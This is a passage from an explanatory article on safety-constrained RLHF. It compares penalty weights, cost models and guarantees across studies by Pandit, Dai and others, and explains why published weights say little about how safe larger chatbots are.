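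The printed bound is enough only if rewards can't be negative. If they range from −10 to 10, an unsafe model can earn up to 20 points more than a safe one, so the guarantee requires twice the printed weight. Pandit and colleagues use what they call a moderate λ and don't calculate R_max, so the theorem doesn't establish how safe their trained model is. They also state that the guarantee covers the average, not each answer.

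Their case against the older cost model is stronger. Six answers to a prompt produce 15 pairs to compare but only six labels of harmful or harmless, so the comparisons can dominate training. The model may then give a harmless answer a high cost just because the other answers were even safer. In one example, it classified a refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". A larger penalty weight would punish such a refusal more heavily. Their own cost model learns only from labels and agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time.

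However, Dai and colleagues had also tested a classifier as the source of the cost, and it improved safety much less than their combined model. The two groups used different data, which may explain the disagreement. People preferred answers from Pandit and colleagues' model about 60% of the time for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, so that result doesn't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

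Other work keeps the limit and tries to make it more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that the learned multiplier does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit. Its method replaces the limit on average cost with a requirement that must hold with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model writes its answer, so a new trade-off does not require retraining.

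### What a published weight tells an outsider

Some researchers publish their weights, but the numbers are hard to compare. The therapy chatbot's weight of 0.1 multiplies a yes-or-no flag, while the weights of 1 and 2 in the 2023 experiment multiply a cost with no upper limit. Girgis and colleagues describe a 2025 study that scored politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety and gave each a weight of 1. Each score's influence also depends on how widely it varies, so equal weights don't necessarily make politeness matter as much as safety. According to Dai and colleagues, the approach behind Meta's Llama 2 chatbot also required developers to adjust the weights on reward and cost by hand.

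To work out the exchange rate, an outsider would therefore need the penalty weight, the reward model, the judge and its error rates, and the normalisation method. The language models in the main experiments here had at most seven billion parameters, so their penalty weights are no guide to the ones companies use for their largest chatbots.
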